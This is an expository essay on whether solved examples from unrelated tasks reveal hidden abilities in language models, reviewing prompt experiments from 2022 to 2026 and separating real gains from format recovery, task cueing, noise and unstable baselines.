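# Examples from Other Tasks as a Test for Hidden Abilities in Language Models

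## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how text continues. People use it by writing a prompt, which is the text the model then continues, and researchers judge its abilities by putting questions in the prompt and scoring the answers. The score depends on the prompt as well as on the model. Sometimes a model fails a task when asked directly but succeeds when the prompt also contains a solved problem from a different task.

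Suppose a tester gives a small model this puzzle. Five runners finish a race. Ana finished ahead of Dev, Eva ahead of Ben, Dev ahead of Cleo, and Ben ahead of Ana. Who came third? The model answers "Dev", which is wrong. The tester rewords the question, lists the five names as options, and asks for a careful answer, but gets a wrong name every time. Then the tester puts an unrelated, solved arithmetic problem in front of the puzzle: a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30, so 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18, and 18 rolls are left. Now the model writes out the order of the runners clue by clue and answers "Ana", which is right. The model may have been able to order runners all along without the earlier prompts bringing this out, but several other explanations also fit these results.

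### Prompts with and without examples

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It uses "in-context learning" to mean that a model adapts to a task from the text of the prompt alone, while its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no solved example. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Each example, called a demonstration, consists of a question and its answer, sometimes with the reasoning in between. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple few-shot prompt, which pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves a blank after "goodbye". Demonstrations often improve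 performance. On the question set TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

Those demonstrations came from the task under test. The baker's problem did not. The task under test is the target task, the task that supplies the demonstration is the source task, and a cross-domain demonstration is one whose source task differs from the target in subject, answer format or reasoning procedure. Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, write the set-up as a formula:

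ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | d_s, x_s, y_s, d_t, x_t)

The prompt consists of a description of the source task (d_s), a source question and its answer (x_s, y_s), a description of the target task (d_t) and the target question (x_t). It contains no solved example of the target task. The model's answer ŷ is the continuation y that it gives the highest probability.

The word "learning" in "in-context learning" implies more than its inventors meant. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognizes patterns that it met in training. Cross-domain demonstrations, which are examples from a different task, make that question easier to investigate because an arithmetic problem about bread rolls teaches a model little about how to put runners in order.

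### Four conditions

In its strict form, the claim that a demonstration revealed a hidden ability has four parts:

1. Without the demonstration, the model fails under every reasonable prompt.
2. With the demonstration, the model succeeds.
3. The demonstration carries no information about the answers to the target questions.
4. The gain recurs on fresh questions, which played no part in the choice of the demonstration.

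A reasonable prompt may reword the question, specify the form of the answer, or simply ask the model to work step by step, but it may not give away the answer or explain how to find it. The request to work step by step matters for the runners puzzle because the solution in the baker example happens to show its steps. If "go through the clues one at a time" also gets the model to answer "Ana", the baker example was unnecessary and the strict claim fails. The model would still have the ability, but it would have been easier to elicit than the tester thought.

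With five names to choose from, blind guessing scores 20%, which is the chance level. A useful result has to beat both the chance level and the model's own zero-shot score. Published experiments are seldom as clear-cut as the invented case of the baker and the runners. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested a similar pairing by placing solved school-arithmetic problems before logic puzzles. The score of the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, rose from about 79% to between 86% and 90%, depending on how the researchers picked the examples. But the model already solved most of the puzzles unaided, so the strict claim could apply at most to the minority it got wrong without the examples and right with them, and an average score does not identify those puzzles.

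Information about the answers can leak in ways that are easy to miss. If the demonstration ends in "C" and the model tends to repeat that letter, it will get every target question whose answer is C right, whether or not it can solve them. Chatterjee and colleagues found that models tend to reuse the source task's set of answers in the target task. Such copying can also lower a score. A drop in score caused by demonstrations from another task is called negative transfer.

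The most troublesome term in the list is "every reasonable prompt", because nobody can try them all. Solved examples are only one part of a prompt that affects what a model does. Lampinen and colleagues collect cases in which explanations, role descriptions and even unsolved practice problems improved performance. In one case, a sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" worked better than a simple few-shot prompt. A claim that a model fails on "every prompt" can therefore only mean that it failed on every prompt tried, and the strength of the claim depends on which prompts those were.

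A recent pair of studies shows how much a conclusion can depend on the list. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models read a long random walk over a hidden grid in which each place has a word attached, and then had to apply a rule about positions on that grid. They did badly, even when the prompt included three worked examples that all used the same words in the same places. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave each worked example its own assignment of words to places and included up to 32 examples. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. The prompts may not be the only difference between the two studies, but anyone who had stopped at the first would have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

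### Three kinds of distance

A source task can be far from the target in three separate respects.

Tasks can differ most obviously in subject. For example, a multiple-choice question about cell biology and one about contract law cover different subjects, but they have the same answer format and both require recalling a fact and picking an option.

Answer format can change while the subject stays put. A yes-or-no question about volcanoes might precede a question about volcanoes with four lettered options.

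The reasoning procedure is the steps the solver must take to get from the question to the answer. The baker's problem requires computing one quantity from others, while the problem about the runners requires combining constraints until only one order is left. Two tasks can have different reasoning procedures even if both are about races and have one-word answers.

Whether the two tasks share a procedure probably matters most for the claim, because the model can learn a shared procedure from the demonstration. If the source and target are both collections of ordering puzzles, the worked solution shows how to solve ordering puzzles, and the model may succeed because it learned the method from the example. Success is then much weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it would be if the tasks were unrelated. Liu and colleagues count both kinds of pair as cross-domain. Five of their six datasets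 test logical or analytical reasoning and the sixth tests school arithmetic, so most of their source–target pairs are closely related.

Dataset names can also make the questions in a prompt seem less alike than they are. Chatterjee and colleagues call a source task dissimilar only if both its topic and its format are disjoint from those of every target task. Yet for each target question, they searched the source dataset for the example closest to it in meaning. A prompt may therefore pair two fairly similar questions from distant datasets.

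### Other explanations for a gain

If the score goes up, at least six explanations are possible, and they imply different things about the model as it was before anyone added the demonstration.

The least interesting explanation is format recovery, in which the score rises only because the answers now come in a form that the scorer accepts. The usual warning sign is a score below chance. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 4.6% zero-shot on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, so guessing would earn about 25%. Putting one yes-or-no reading question before each item raised the score to 35.0%. Since a model that knew no science could still get about 25% by guessing, most of the zero-shot output was probably not usable answers. The rise to 25% is therefore no evidence about the model's knowledge of science,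 though the last ten points could be. Brown and colleagues noted this difficulty early, calling zero-shot testing "unfairly hard" in some cases because even a person asked for a table of 200-metre world records might not know what the table should contain.

A demonstration can also help the model identify which task is meant. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reviews work that treats demonstrations as evidence from which the model infers the underlying task. On this view, the model already had the skill but needed a cue to use it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, isolated this effect by giving the demonstrations random labels from the correct set of answers, so that the examples showed the kind of question and the kind of answer but no reliable link between them. Even small models still beat chance, and neither size nor more examples improved this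 much. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had already found that random labels barely hurt performance. The explanation needs some stretching to cover a cross-domain demonstration. Taken literally, the baker's problem is evidence that the task is arithmetic, but it could convey something broader, such as "this is a test question, and it wants one definite answer".

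The demonstration may instead start a reasoning procedure that the model already had. The baker's solution is written in steps, so the model writes steps about the runners too, and the answer is easy once the partial order is written down. Liu and colleagues explain their gains in roughly this way. In one case they illustrate, the model skipped a necessary intermediate link when it reasoned without an example, but included it when the prompt contained an example with a compatible structure.

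A fourth possibility is that the model already held the needed information, but in a form that its later processing did not use. The clearest instance is the grid experiment, in which Matsutani and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a model's internal activations, to recover the map of the grid. The probes did about equally well whether the prompt held no worked rounds or 32. However, when the researchers erased the map from the activations, the model's answers suffered more if the prompt had worked rounds. So the model built the map either way but relied on it more when it had worked rounds. Those rounds posed the same task with different words, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not whether examples from a different task could trigger it.

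Learning from the prompt is the main alternative to any explanation based on hidden abilities. To measure it, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that a model could succeed only by learning the new pairing from the examples. Performance depended heavily on model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest models tested in two of three families matched their own scores with ordinary labels. Models can evidently learn something new from a prompt, but the researchers concede that the line between this and recognition is blurry, because a model that seems to learn a new pairing may be mapping it back onto a concept from training.

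The last candidate is noise. Models often choose their words partly at random, and small changes in a prompt can change answers arbitrarily. If the model guesses blindly among the five runners each time, and the tester tries 20 different arithmetic problems in front of the one puzzle, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The gain therefore has to recur on fresh questions.

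If the explanation is noise or learning from the prompt, the claim of a hidden ability fails. If it is format recovery, the claim remains undecided, because the old score measured so little. In the other three explanations, the model already had the ability, and they differ in whether it lacked the cue, the first step, or access to the information.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

Performance is what a model does on particular questions under a particular prompt. Capability is what it can do, which researchers mostly infer from performance, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes. The survey distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. It also describes two ways to define having a capability. Under the first, a model has the capability if its outputs match a function g, such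 as addition, across a set of inputs A. Under the second, a model can add if any circuit in the network can add, even if that circuit is never active. The model in the runners example, before the baker is introduced, could fail the first test and pass the second.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a definition that brings the prompt in explicitly. A model M has a capability if its average score

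E[m(M; q, p)], over questions q from Q and prompts p from P,

stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives minor changes of wording. Everything then turns on P. If P contains only plain instructions, the runners' model lacks the capability. If P contains prompts that open with some solved problem, the model may have it. The paper handles this by calling a capability latent when prompting or steering (direct adjustment of a model's internal activations) can bring it out, and absent when only training can supply it.

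Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, whether by prompting, tools or light training, while teaching gives the model information or skill that it lacked. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could show if better elicited. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, stress that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can have exactly the same zero-shot score, so the score cannot tell them apart. They add that the difference matters in practice because a latent ability may need very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. They propose excess description length (EDL), which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model absorbs from training examples.

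A model can do something if some prompt gets it to do it reliably, so one such prompt is enough to show the ability. Showing that it cannot would mean ruling out every prompt, including those nobody has written. A model may also fail because of some side demand of the test, as Hu and Frank (2024) argue, by analogy with young children, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A successful prompt has to work over many questions, since a single right answer out of five options is weak evidence. If the model correctly orders 45 of 50 new sets of runners when the baker example comes first, it can order runners, even though other prompts failed. Showing that it could do so before it read about the baker would also require ruling out that the prompt taught it how.

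## Early prompt experiments, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups put examples from one task in front of questions from another. They wanted to know how robust a prompting method was, or how to avoid writing new examples for every task, and none set out to test the strict claim. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the scores don't indicate what a current model would do. The studies are still useful because the groups published enough detail to check the gains against the other explanations, and most of the gains shrink considerably once those are accounted for.

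### Commonsense examples before arithmetic

Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a question makes a large model write out its reasoning and solve many more arithmetic problems. In a small cross-domain experiment, they also gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, arithmetic problems preceded by worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One example is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. Its solution starts from the idea that the answer should be a place for groceries, then compares the options to arrive at the grocery cart.

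They tried this on two arithmetic datasets. AQUA-RAT questions have five lettered options, like the commonsense examples, while MultiArith questions require a number.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Commonsense examples with reasoning | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Arithmetic examples with reasoning | 39.0% | 88.2% |

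On AQUA-RAT, the model initially scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing. With the commonsense examples, it answered 24 more of the 254 questions correctly. Format recovery can explain little of this gain, because the prompt already ended with "Among A through E, the answer is", which almost forces the model to answer with a letter. The gain is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, although Kojima and colleagues ran each prompt with examples only once.

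The MultiArith gain is less certain. The score without examples was 17.7% when the prompt ended in "The answer (arabic numerals) is", but 22.7% when it ended in "The answer is". Compared with the higher score, the commonsense examples added 4.3 percentage points, or 26 questions out of 600, which could be luck. In the only transcript the paper prints, Paige and her friends earn a point for every 4 pounds of paper they recycle, and they recycled 14 and 2 pounds. The model answered 3 points without showing any working, but the right answer is 4. The commonsense solutions all work by comparing options, which MultiArith problems don't have.

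The commonsense examples raised accuracy by a similar number of points on AQUA-RAT and MultiArith. On AQUA-RAT, this was about 86% of the gain from telling the model to think step by step, but on MultiArith it was only about 15%. Kojima and colleagues took this as a sign that models use examples mostly to infer the format of the answer.

The experiment meets the strict claim's second condition, at least in the loose sense that scores rose, but fails the first, because a plain instruction did as well as the commonsense examples on one dataset and far better on the other. The instruction had to be about reasoning. "Let's think" alone brought accuracy on MultiArith to 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and a remark about a good restaurant nearby gave 17.5%, so extra text alone did not help. Given eight arithmetic word problems with answers but no reasoning, the model solved only 33.8% of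 the MultiArith problems. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that it could solve a third of these problems, when it could solve more than three quarters.

### Fifty pairs of tasks

Chatterjee and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of the period, placing one solved example from a source task before each target question. They paired ten source tasks with five target tasks, making 50 pairs. The source tasks included sorting news stories by topic, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, labelling each word with its part of speech, and rating film reviews as positive or negative. The target tasks were ARC-Challenge and SciQ (science questions), MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams), Social-i-QA (questions about social situations) and Financial-Phrasebank (classifying sentences of financial news as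 positive, negative or neutral). Each target task had about 500 questions, and the researchers matched these by meaning with examples from a pool of up to 10,000 per source task.

They tested LLaMA-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). Averaged over all 50 pairs, one example raised the smaller LLaMA-2 model's score from 18.4% to 38.1%, a relative gain of 107%. The larger LLaMA-2 model rose from 47.5% to 56.4%, a relative gain of 18.6%, and GPT-3.5 rose from 69.8% to 72.0%, a relative gain of 3.2%.

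The 107% looks spectacular until one works out what guessing would earn. Three of the target tasks have four possible answers and two have three, so the chance level is

(3 × 25% + 2 × 33.3%) / 5 ≈ 28.3%.

The small model's zero-shot average was therefore ten points below guessing, the usual sign of answers that the scorer cannot use, and about half of its gain only brought it up to that level. One of the errors that Chatterjee and colleagues print shows how this happens. The question asks for the process by which minerals glow under ultraviolet light, and the 13-billion-parameter model wrote "fluorescence". This is correct, but the scorer wanted the letter D and marked it wrong. (The example in that prompt was a yes-or-no question about ultraviolet lamps, which also shows how close in subject two "dissimilar" tasks could come.)

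The researchers also tried examples picked at random instead of matched by meaning. With random news stories and their topics placed before the questions, the small model scored 26.6% on ARC-Challenge and 26.1% on MedMCQA. It had scored under 5% on both tests without an example, and chance is 25% on both. The news stories apparently got the model to answer in letters, but its answers were about as accurate as guesses.

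An appendix to the paper contains a better test, which uses forced choice. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the allowed answers and took the highest, instead of letting it write freely. This removes format recovery, since every answer is in an acceptable form. The table gives the results for the small model, with the scores for one example averaged over the ten source tasks.

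| Target task | Chance | Free answer, no example | Free answer, one example | Forced choice, no example | Forced choice, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0% | 4.6% | 37.0% | 38.8% | 38.0% |
| MedMCQA | 25.0% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% | 28.2% |
| SciQ | 25.0% | 8.0% | 45.7% | 59.6% | 43.7% |
| Social-i-QA | 33.3% | 41.1% | 41.8% | 47.1% | 42.6% |
| Financial-Phrasebank | 33.3% | 34.1% | 38.9% | 36.3% | 53.9% |
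| Average | 28.3% | 18.4% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 41.3% |

Under forced choice, the average gain from adding an example from another task disappears. The model knew some school science that its free answers without an example didn't show, but restricting the answer to four letters was enough to reveal it. With free answers, a yes-or-no reading question used as the example had raised the ARC-Challenge score from 4.6% to 35.0%, ten points above chance. With forced choice, the model scored 38.8% without that example and 36.0% with it, so the whole rise, including the part above chance, was format recovery.

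MedMCQA is a more extreme case. The free-answer score rose more than sixfold, but on average the model ended up barely better than guessing, with or without forced choice. On SciQ, the example fixed the answer format, but it lowered the score by 16 points once format was no longer an issue.

The larger LLaMA-2 shows the same pattern in a milder form. One example raised its free-answer score on SciQ from 55.8% to an average of 78.2%, but it scored 82.0% under forced choice with no example. Over all five target tasks, one example raised its forced-choice score by 2.4 points, from 58.2% to 60.6%.

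Some source tasks helped beyond repairing the format. On ARC-Challenge with forced choice, the small model's score rose from 38.8% to between 45% and 47% when the example came from ARC-Easy, Commonsense-QA or RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams. All three are multiple-choice tasks with lettered options, and ARC-Easy consists of easier questions from the same collection as the target. The model may have picked up how to match an option to its letter, or the example may have made the task clearer. Because these source tasks are so similar to the target, the gains are little evidence that examples from less similar tasks would help.

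Chatterjee and colleagues knew of the problem and calculated the gains separately for the five source tasks they class as dissimilar. The gains were 80.5% for the small LLaMA-2, 11.4% for the larger one and 0.5% for GPT-3.5. Without the two tasks that require a label for every word, the gains were 105.9%, 22.8% and 4%. These figures also come from free answers. The pairs with dissimilar source tasks matter most to the claim, but almost none of their gain remains with forced choice. The five tasks lowered the small model's average from 41.6% to 39.2% and raised the larger model's from 58.2% to 59.3%.

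A version of the small LLaMA-2 that Meta had trained for conversation did not need an example. It averaged 54.0% without one and 49.5% with one. In this study the benefit shrank as the models got better at answering without an example, whereas Liu and colleagues, testing newer models in 2026, found more gains in the larger models and more losses in the smaller ones.

### The exception: financial news

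GPT-3.5's average improvement came entirely from one dataset, Financial-Phrasebank. On the other four tasks, an example from another task lowered its average from 72.9% to 71.7%. On Financial-Phrasebank, GPT-3.5 scored 57.5% without an example, well above the chance level of 33.3%, and 83.6% after one news story labelled by topic. A topic label such as "sports" or "business" doesn't indicate whether a different sentence is good or bad news for a company. Examples from nine of the ten source tasks raised the score, and the average over all ten was 73.4%.

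Part of GPT-3.5's gain may also be format recovery, in which the scorer can now read answers it could not read before. Chatterjee and colleagues report forced choice only for the two LLaMA-2 models, so this can't be ruled out. Format recovery is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because both LLaMA-2 models still improve on this task under forced choice. The smaller model rose from 36.3% to 53.9% and the larger from 62.1% to 72.8%, and all ten source tasks helped both models.

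A likely explanation is that the models gave one of the three labels too often and the example corrected this. The small model's scores offer some support. It scored 33.3% when the prompt contained one solved example from Financial-Phrasebank itself, and 65.0% when a film review replaced that example. The three labels are about equally common in the test set, so a model that gives the same label every time would score about a third. A real example of the task would normally help more than a film review, so its main effect here may have been to suggest a label to repeat. A count of how often the model gave each label would settle the matter, but the researchers did not publish one.

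Another of their experiments suggests that GPT-3.5 already had most of the skill. They had it label eight sentences of financial news zero-shot, then used those sentences with its own labels as demonstrations, so the prompt contained no outside information about the right answers. GPT-3.5 scored 86.2% with these demonstrations, compared with 80.4% when people supplied the labels.

This result is the early experiments' best candidate for a revealed ability, but it falls short of the strict claim. A model that gets 57.5% right with three options has not failed the task. The researchers also tried only one zero-shot wording, so a sentence such as "many of these statements are neutral" might have helped as much as the news story did. The 83.6% figure is the best of ten results, and the average of 73.4% is a fairer measure of an unrelated example's effect.

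### Copied labels and extra examples

Examples could also sharply reduce performance. After an example in which every word carried a part-of-speech tag, LLaMA-2 13B answered a question about the mood of a financial sentence with a string of tags. On Financial-Phrasebank, examples from the two word-labelling tasks lowered the small model's score from 34.1% to 1.4% and 0.4%. With forced choice, it scored 50.5% and 53.5% after the same examples, better than with no example. The negative transfer was therefore also a format problem, since the model could still tell good news from bad but answered in the wrong vocabulary.

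The model sometimes copied the answer from a similar example question. In one case, the example was a question about which object orbits a planet and reflects light, with the answer "D" for the Moon. The target question was which set contains only objects that shine by reflected light, and the model wrongly answered "D" again. Matching examples by meaning probably encourages this, because the model is more likely to reuse an answer when the two questions are similar. But random examples gave worse results overall. With a random Commonsense-QA question as the example, the small model scored 0% on four of the five target tasks.

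The task descriptions helped keep the two sets of answers apart. When Chatterjee and colleagues removed the source task's description, the small model's average fell from 38.1% to 33.8% and the larger model's from 56.4% to 51.6%.

After the first example, adding more from the same source task left scores flat on most target tasks and lowered them on some. Mixing source tasks did not help either. The small model averaged 47.8% with four examples from the four best source tasks, and 48.3% with a single RACE example. If the model were learning a method from the examples, one would expect more examples to make the method clearer. The flat scores fit better with the model picking up a cue or a format, which one example can convey in full. Pan and colleagues similarly found that adding more demonstrations with random labels made little difference.

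To find out why some source tasks worked better than others, the researchers measured how similar the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, were for the descriptions of a source task and a target task. For four of the five targets, the source task with the most similar activations in the final layer also helped most. They then ranked the ten source tasks by similarity at every layer of the small model and compared this with their ranking by gain. The rank correlation was between 0.47 and 0.87 in the first layer, dropped to around zero or below by the fourth, and ended between 0.49 and 0.90 in the last. From this they concluded that the signal from the example takes effect mainly in the later layers.

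The correlation is real but hard to interpret. Descriptions that mention four lettered options resemble each other, and the descriptions of ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are identical. The gains in the comparison came from free answers, where most of the improvement was format recovery. Similar activations may therefore show only that two tasks require the same kind of answer. Repeating the analysis with the forced-choice scores would show whether this explains the correlation.

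### What demonstrations supply besides content

If an example about sports news can help with financial news, demonstrations must supply something other than information about the task. Min and colleagues tested which parts of a demonstration matter, using examples from the target task itself, usually 16 per prompt, with 26 datasets and six language models. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by at most about 5 points, and in some set-ups demonstrations with only wrong labels kept more than 90% of their benefit. Format recovery cannot explain these benefits, because the models chose among the allowed labels in every condition, including the one without demonstrations.

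The researchers then replaced the questions in the examples with random sentences from a news corpus, which lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the question, as is usual. When the prompt contained only questions or only labels, the examples gave almost no benefit or made scores worse. The examples therefore helped by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible, and that an answer follows each question.

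A demonstration from another task pairs a question with an answer, but its text is of a different sort and its possible answers are often wrong for the target task. It should therefore help less than an example from the target task and sometimes mislead, and Chatterjee and colleagues found both effects. They also found that both LLaMA-2 models fell to about chance when demonstrations of the target task used a random set of labels, which is consistent with the result for random English words.

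Min and colleagues suggest that the models had learned these tasks in their original training, and that demonstrations mostly help them find the right one. Their evidence covers only classification and multiple-choice questions, and some results differ sharply from the averages. The largest exception they report is on Financial-Phrasebank, where random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. The result may not apply to worked solutions, which contain more than a label. However, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that when newer models solve mathematics problems, worked solutions also serve mainly to align the format of the output.

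In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023) put the same eight examples, each from a different task, before every question from 119 other tasks. Each example consisted of an instruction, an input and the correct output. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did better with these examples than GPT-3 did without them, although GPT-3 is about 30 times larger. On a subset of 12 tasks, the examples raised GPT-3's average score from 29.7 to 44.2. The researchers chose those 12 partly because scores on them varied a lot between models, so the gain may be larger than usual. Selecting examples for their similarity to the target question gave the same average, 44.2.

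Ye and colleagues also tested damaged examples. With random sentences as inputs, the score stayed at 44.3. With random outputs it fell to 38.3, and with random instructions to 31.2, hardly better than with no examples at all. The examples worked best when their instructions listed the possible answers and the output was one of them, even if the target task called for free writing. Ye and colleagues infer that the examples get the model to focus on the target task's instruction. The examples would then be a cue unrelated to the subject of the target task. Part of the gain could still come from getting the model to answer in the right format, since many of the tasks required an exact match with the reference answer and the original GPT-3 often keeps writing when it should stop.

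Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, applied a similar idea to conversation. A base model has learned only to continue text, so when given a question it may repeat it, add further questions or ramble. Developers normally turn it into an assistant by training it further on good replies and on human preferences. Lin and colleagues instead wrote a fixed prompt with a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges. One is about renewable energy, in another the user asks the model to play a detective questioning a suspect, and in the third the user wants to torture a friend who stole money. The sample replies are friendly and well organized, and in the last one the assistant declines and offers better ideas.

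The researchers tested this prompt on 1,000 varied requests, and OpenAI's models graded the replies from 1 to 5. The base version of LLaMA-2 7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with the fixed prompt, close to the 4.47 averaged by the version Meta had trained as an assistant. With the prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2 70B scored higher than their trained assistant versions (4.63 against 4.44, and 4.74 against 4.67). A different set of three examples worked equally well.

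They also compared the base models with the trained assistants. They had an assistant write a reply, then checked which token (a word or part of a word) the base model ranked first at each position. The assistant's choice was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", which set the tone and structure of a reply. The facts mostly came at positions where the two models agreed.

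Three sample exchanges cannot teach a model the answers to 1,000 other requests, so the model already had whatever knowledge its replies contained. But the scores measure style as well as knowledge. Plain question-and-answer examples raised LLaMA-2 7B only from 2.90 to 3.18, so most of the improvement came from the style of the sample replies and the description of the assistant. Engagement, clarity and safety were three of the six grades, and safety alone rose from 1.57 to 4.29. The grade for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.14 to 4.16, possibly because a base model that stays on the question makes fewer irrelevant claims. In mathematics and coding, where a reply in the right style can still be wrong, the models remained clearly behind OpenAI's, and Lin and colleagues accept that such tasks may still require further training.

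## Reasoning benchmarks tested with examples from other subjects

In 2026, a research team in Shenzhen published three papers that tested examples from other subjects on newer models and on questions that take several steps to solve. Their zero-shot prompt already told the model to think step by step and to end with a line in a fixed form, such as "Final answer: B". These instructions address two weaknesses of the earlier experiments, which had unreadable answers and prompts that didn't request reasoning. Scores with examples were still up to 12 percentage points higher, but scores without examples also varied by several points between runs, so the examples probably don't account for the whole gain.

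### Twenty-five pairings

Liu and colleagues used six benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. In ProntoQA, FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model gets some facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. LogicalDeduction consists mostly of ordering puzzles like the one about the runners, and AR-LSAT consists of analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. AR-LSAT served only as a target and the other five as both source and target, which makes 25 pairings of different benchmarks. The researchers tested 12 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and put one to four solved examples in each prompt.

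They chose the examples in three ways:

- Embedding retrieval uses a separate small model to turn every question into a list of numbers, then picks the source questions whose numbers are most similar to the target question's.
- BM25 picks source questions that share words with the target question, giving more weight to rare words.
- ConE starts from a shortlist of similar examples and keeps those that make the target question easiest for the model to predict. It looks for the lowest value of H(x, c) − H(c), where c is the examples, x is the target question, and H measures how badly the model predicts a text.

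The largest gains were on LogicalDeduction. The table shows how many points the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models gained or lost there.

| Source of examples | 4B, BM25 | 4B, embedding | 4B, ConE | 27B, BM25 | 27B, embedding | 27B, ConE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | −19.7 | +2.0 | +7.0 | +6.3 | +10.3 | +9.3 |
| FOLIO | −19.7 | −2.3 | +1.7 | +9.0 | +8.3 | +11.3 |
| ProofWriter | −19.3 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +9.3 | +12.3 | +10.0 |
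| GSM8K | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +7.0 | +8.3 | +11.7 |

The 27B model gained less on the other benchmarks. Its largest gains were 7.8 points on FOLIO, 6.1 on AR-LSAT and 5.8 on ProofWriter, and no set of logic examples changed its GSM8K score by more than half a point. Examples from school arithmetic, the source most unlike the others, changed the model's scores by between −3.2 and +2.7 points, apart from the gains on LogicalDeduction.

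The 4B model's worst result was on ProntoQA, where LogicalDeduction examples chosen by BM25 lowered its score from 93.0% to 65.4%, a loss of 27.6 points. When embedding retrieval chose the LogicalDeduction examples instead, the loss was only 2.4 points. The model may have been copying answer letters. ProntoQA has only options A and B, so a C or D copied from a LogicalDeduction example would always be wrong.

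The fixed answer line makes format recovery a less likely explanation for the gains but doesn't rule it out. LogicalDeduction has 300 test questions, so a gain of 12.3 points is 37 questions. If about one in eight zero-shot replies lacked a readable final line, and the examples fixed this, format recovery could account for the entire gain. A count of unreadable replies would show whether it does.

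Such a count would also help explain an odd result for Gemma 3 12B, which scored about 92% on GSM8K without examples but only 54% after four solved GSM8K problems chosen by BM25. The example solutions are terse and contain little besides arithmetic, which may have led the model to skip steps or leave out the final line used for scoring.

### Different scores from the same prompt

A model should have one zero-shot score on each benchmark, regardless of which examples the researchers test later. Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely next word. Repeated runs should therefore give the same answers, but the published zero-shot scores differ.

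Subtracting the 4B model's gains on LogicalDeduction from its final scores gives zero-shot scores of about 56%, 61%, 61% and 63%, depending on the source of the examples. This spread is as large as most of the model's gains. Its largest gain, 7.0 points with ProntoQA examples, is measured from the lowest of these scores and would be 0.6 points if measured from the highest.

The 27B model's baselines look more stable in the main results, at 77.7% or 78.7%. However, the same model scored between 82.7% and 83.3% in another set of zero-shot runs, listed in an appendix, from the BM25 experiments. The main results compare the BM25 scores with the lower baseline. ProofWriter examples chosen by BM25 added 9.3 points over that baseline, but only 3.7 over the zero-shot score from their own set of runs.

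Qwen2.5 32B's zero-shot score also differed between the two sets of runs, at 83.0% in one and 88.0% in the other. With one FOLIO example chosen by embedding retrieval, the model scored 87.0%, which is above the first baseline but below the second. Tiny rounding differences on graphics processors can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and long solutions may then diverge. But five points is a large gap for rounding to explain, and the two sets of runs may have differed in some other setting.

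The main results also favour the examples because they appear to show the best score from prompts with one, two, three or four examples, while the zero-shot prompt is tested only once. This can hide large losses. In the main results, arithmetic examples chosen by BM25 left the 4B model's LogicalDeduction score unchanged at 62.7%, but that was the score with one example. With two, three and four examples, it was 48.7%, 39.7% and 44.7%.

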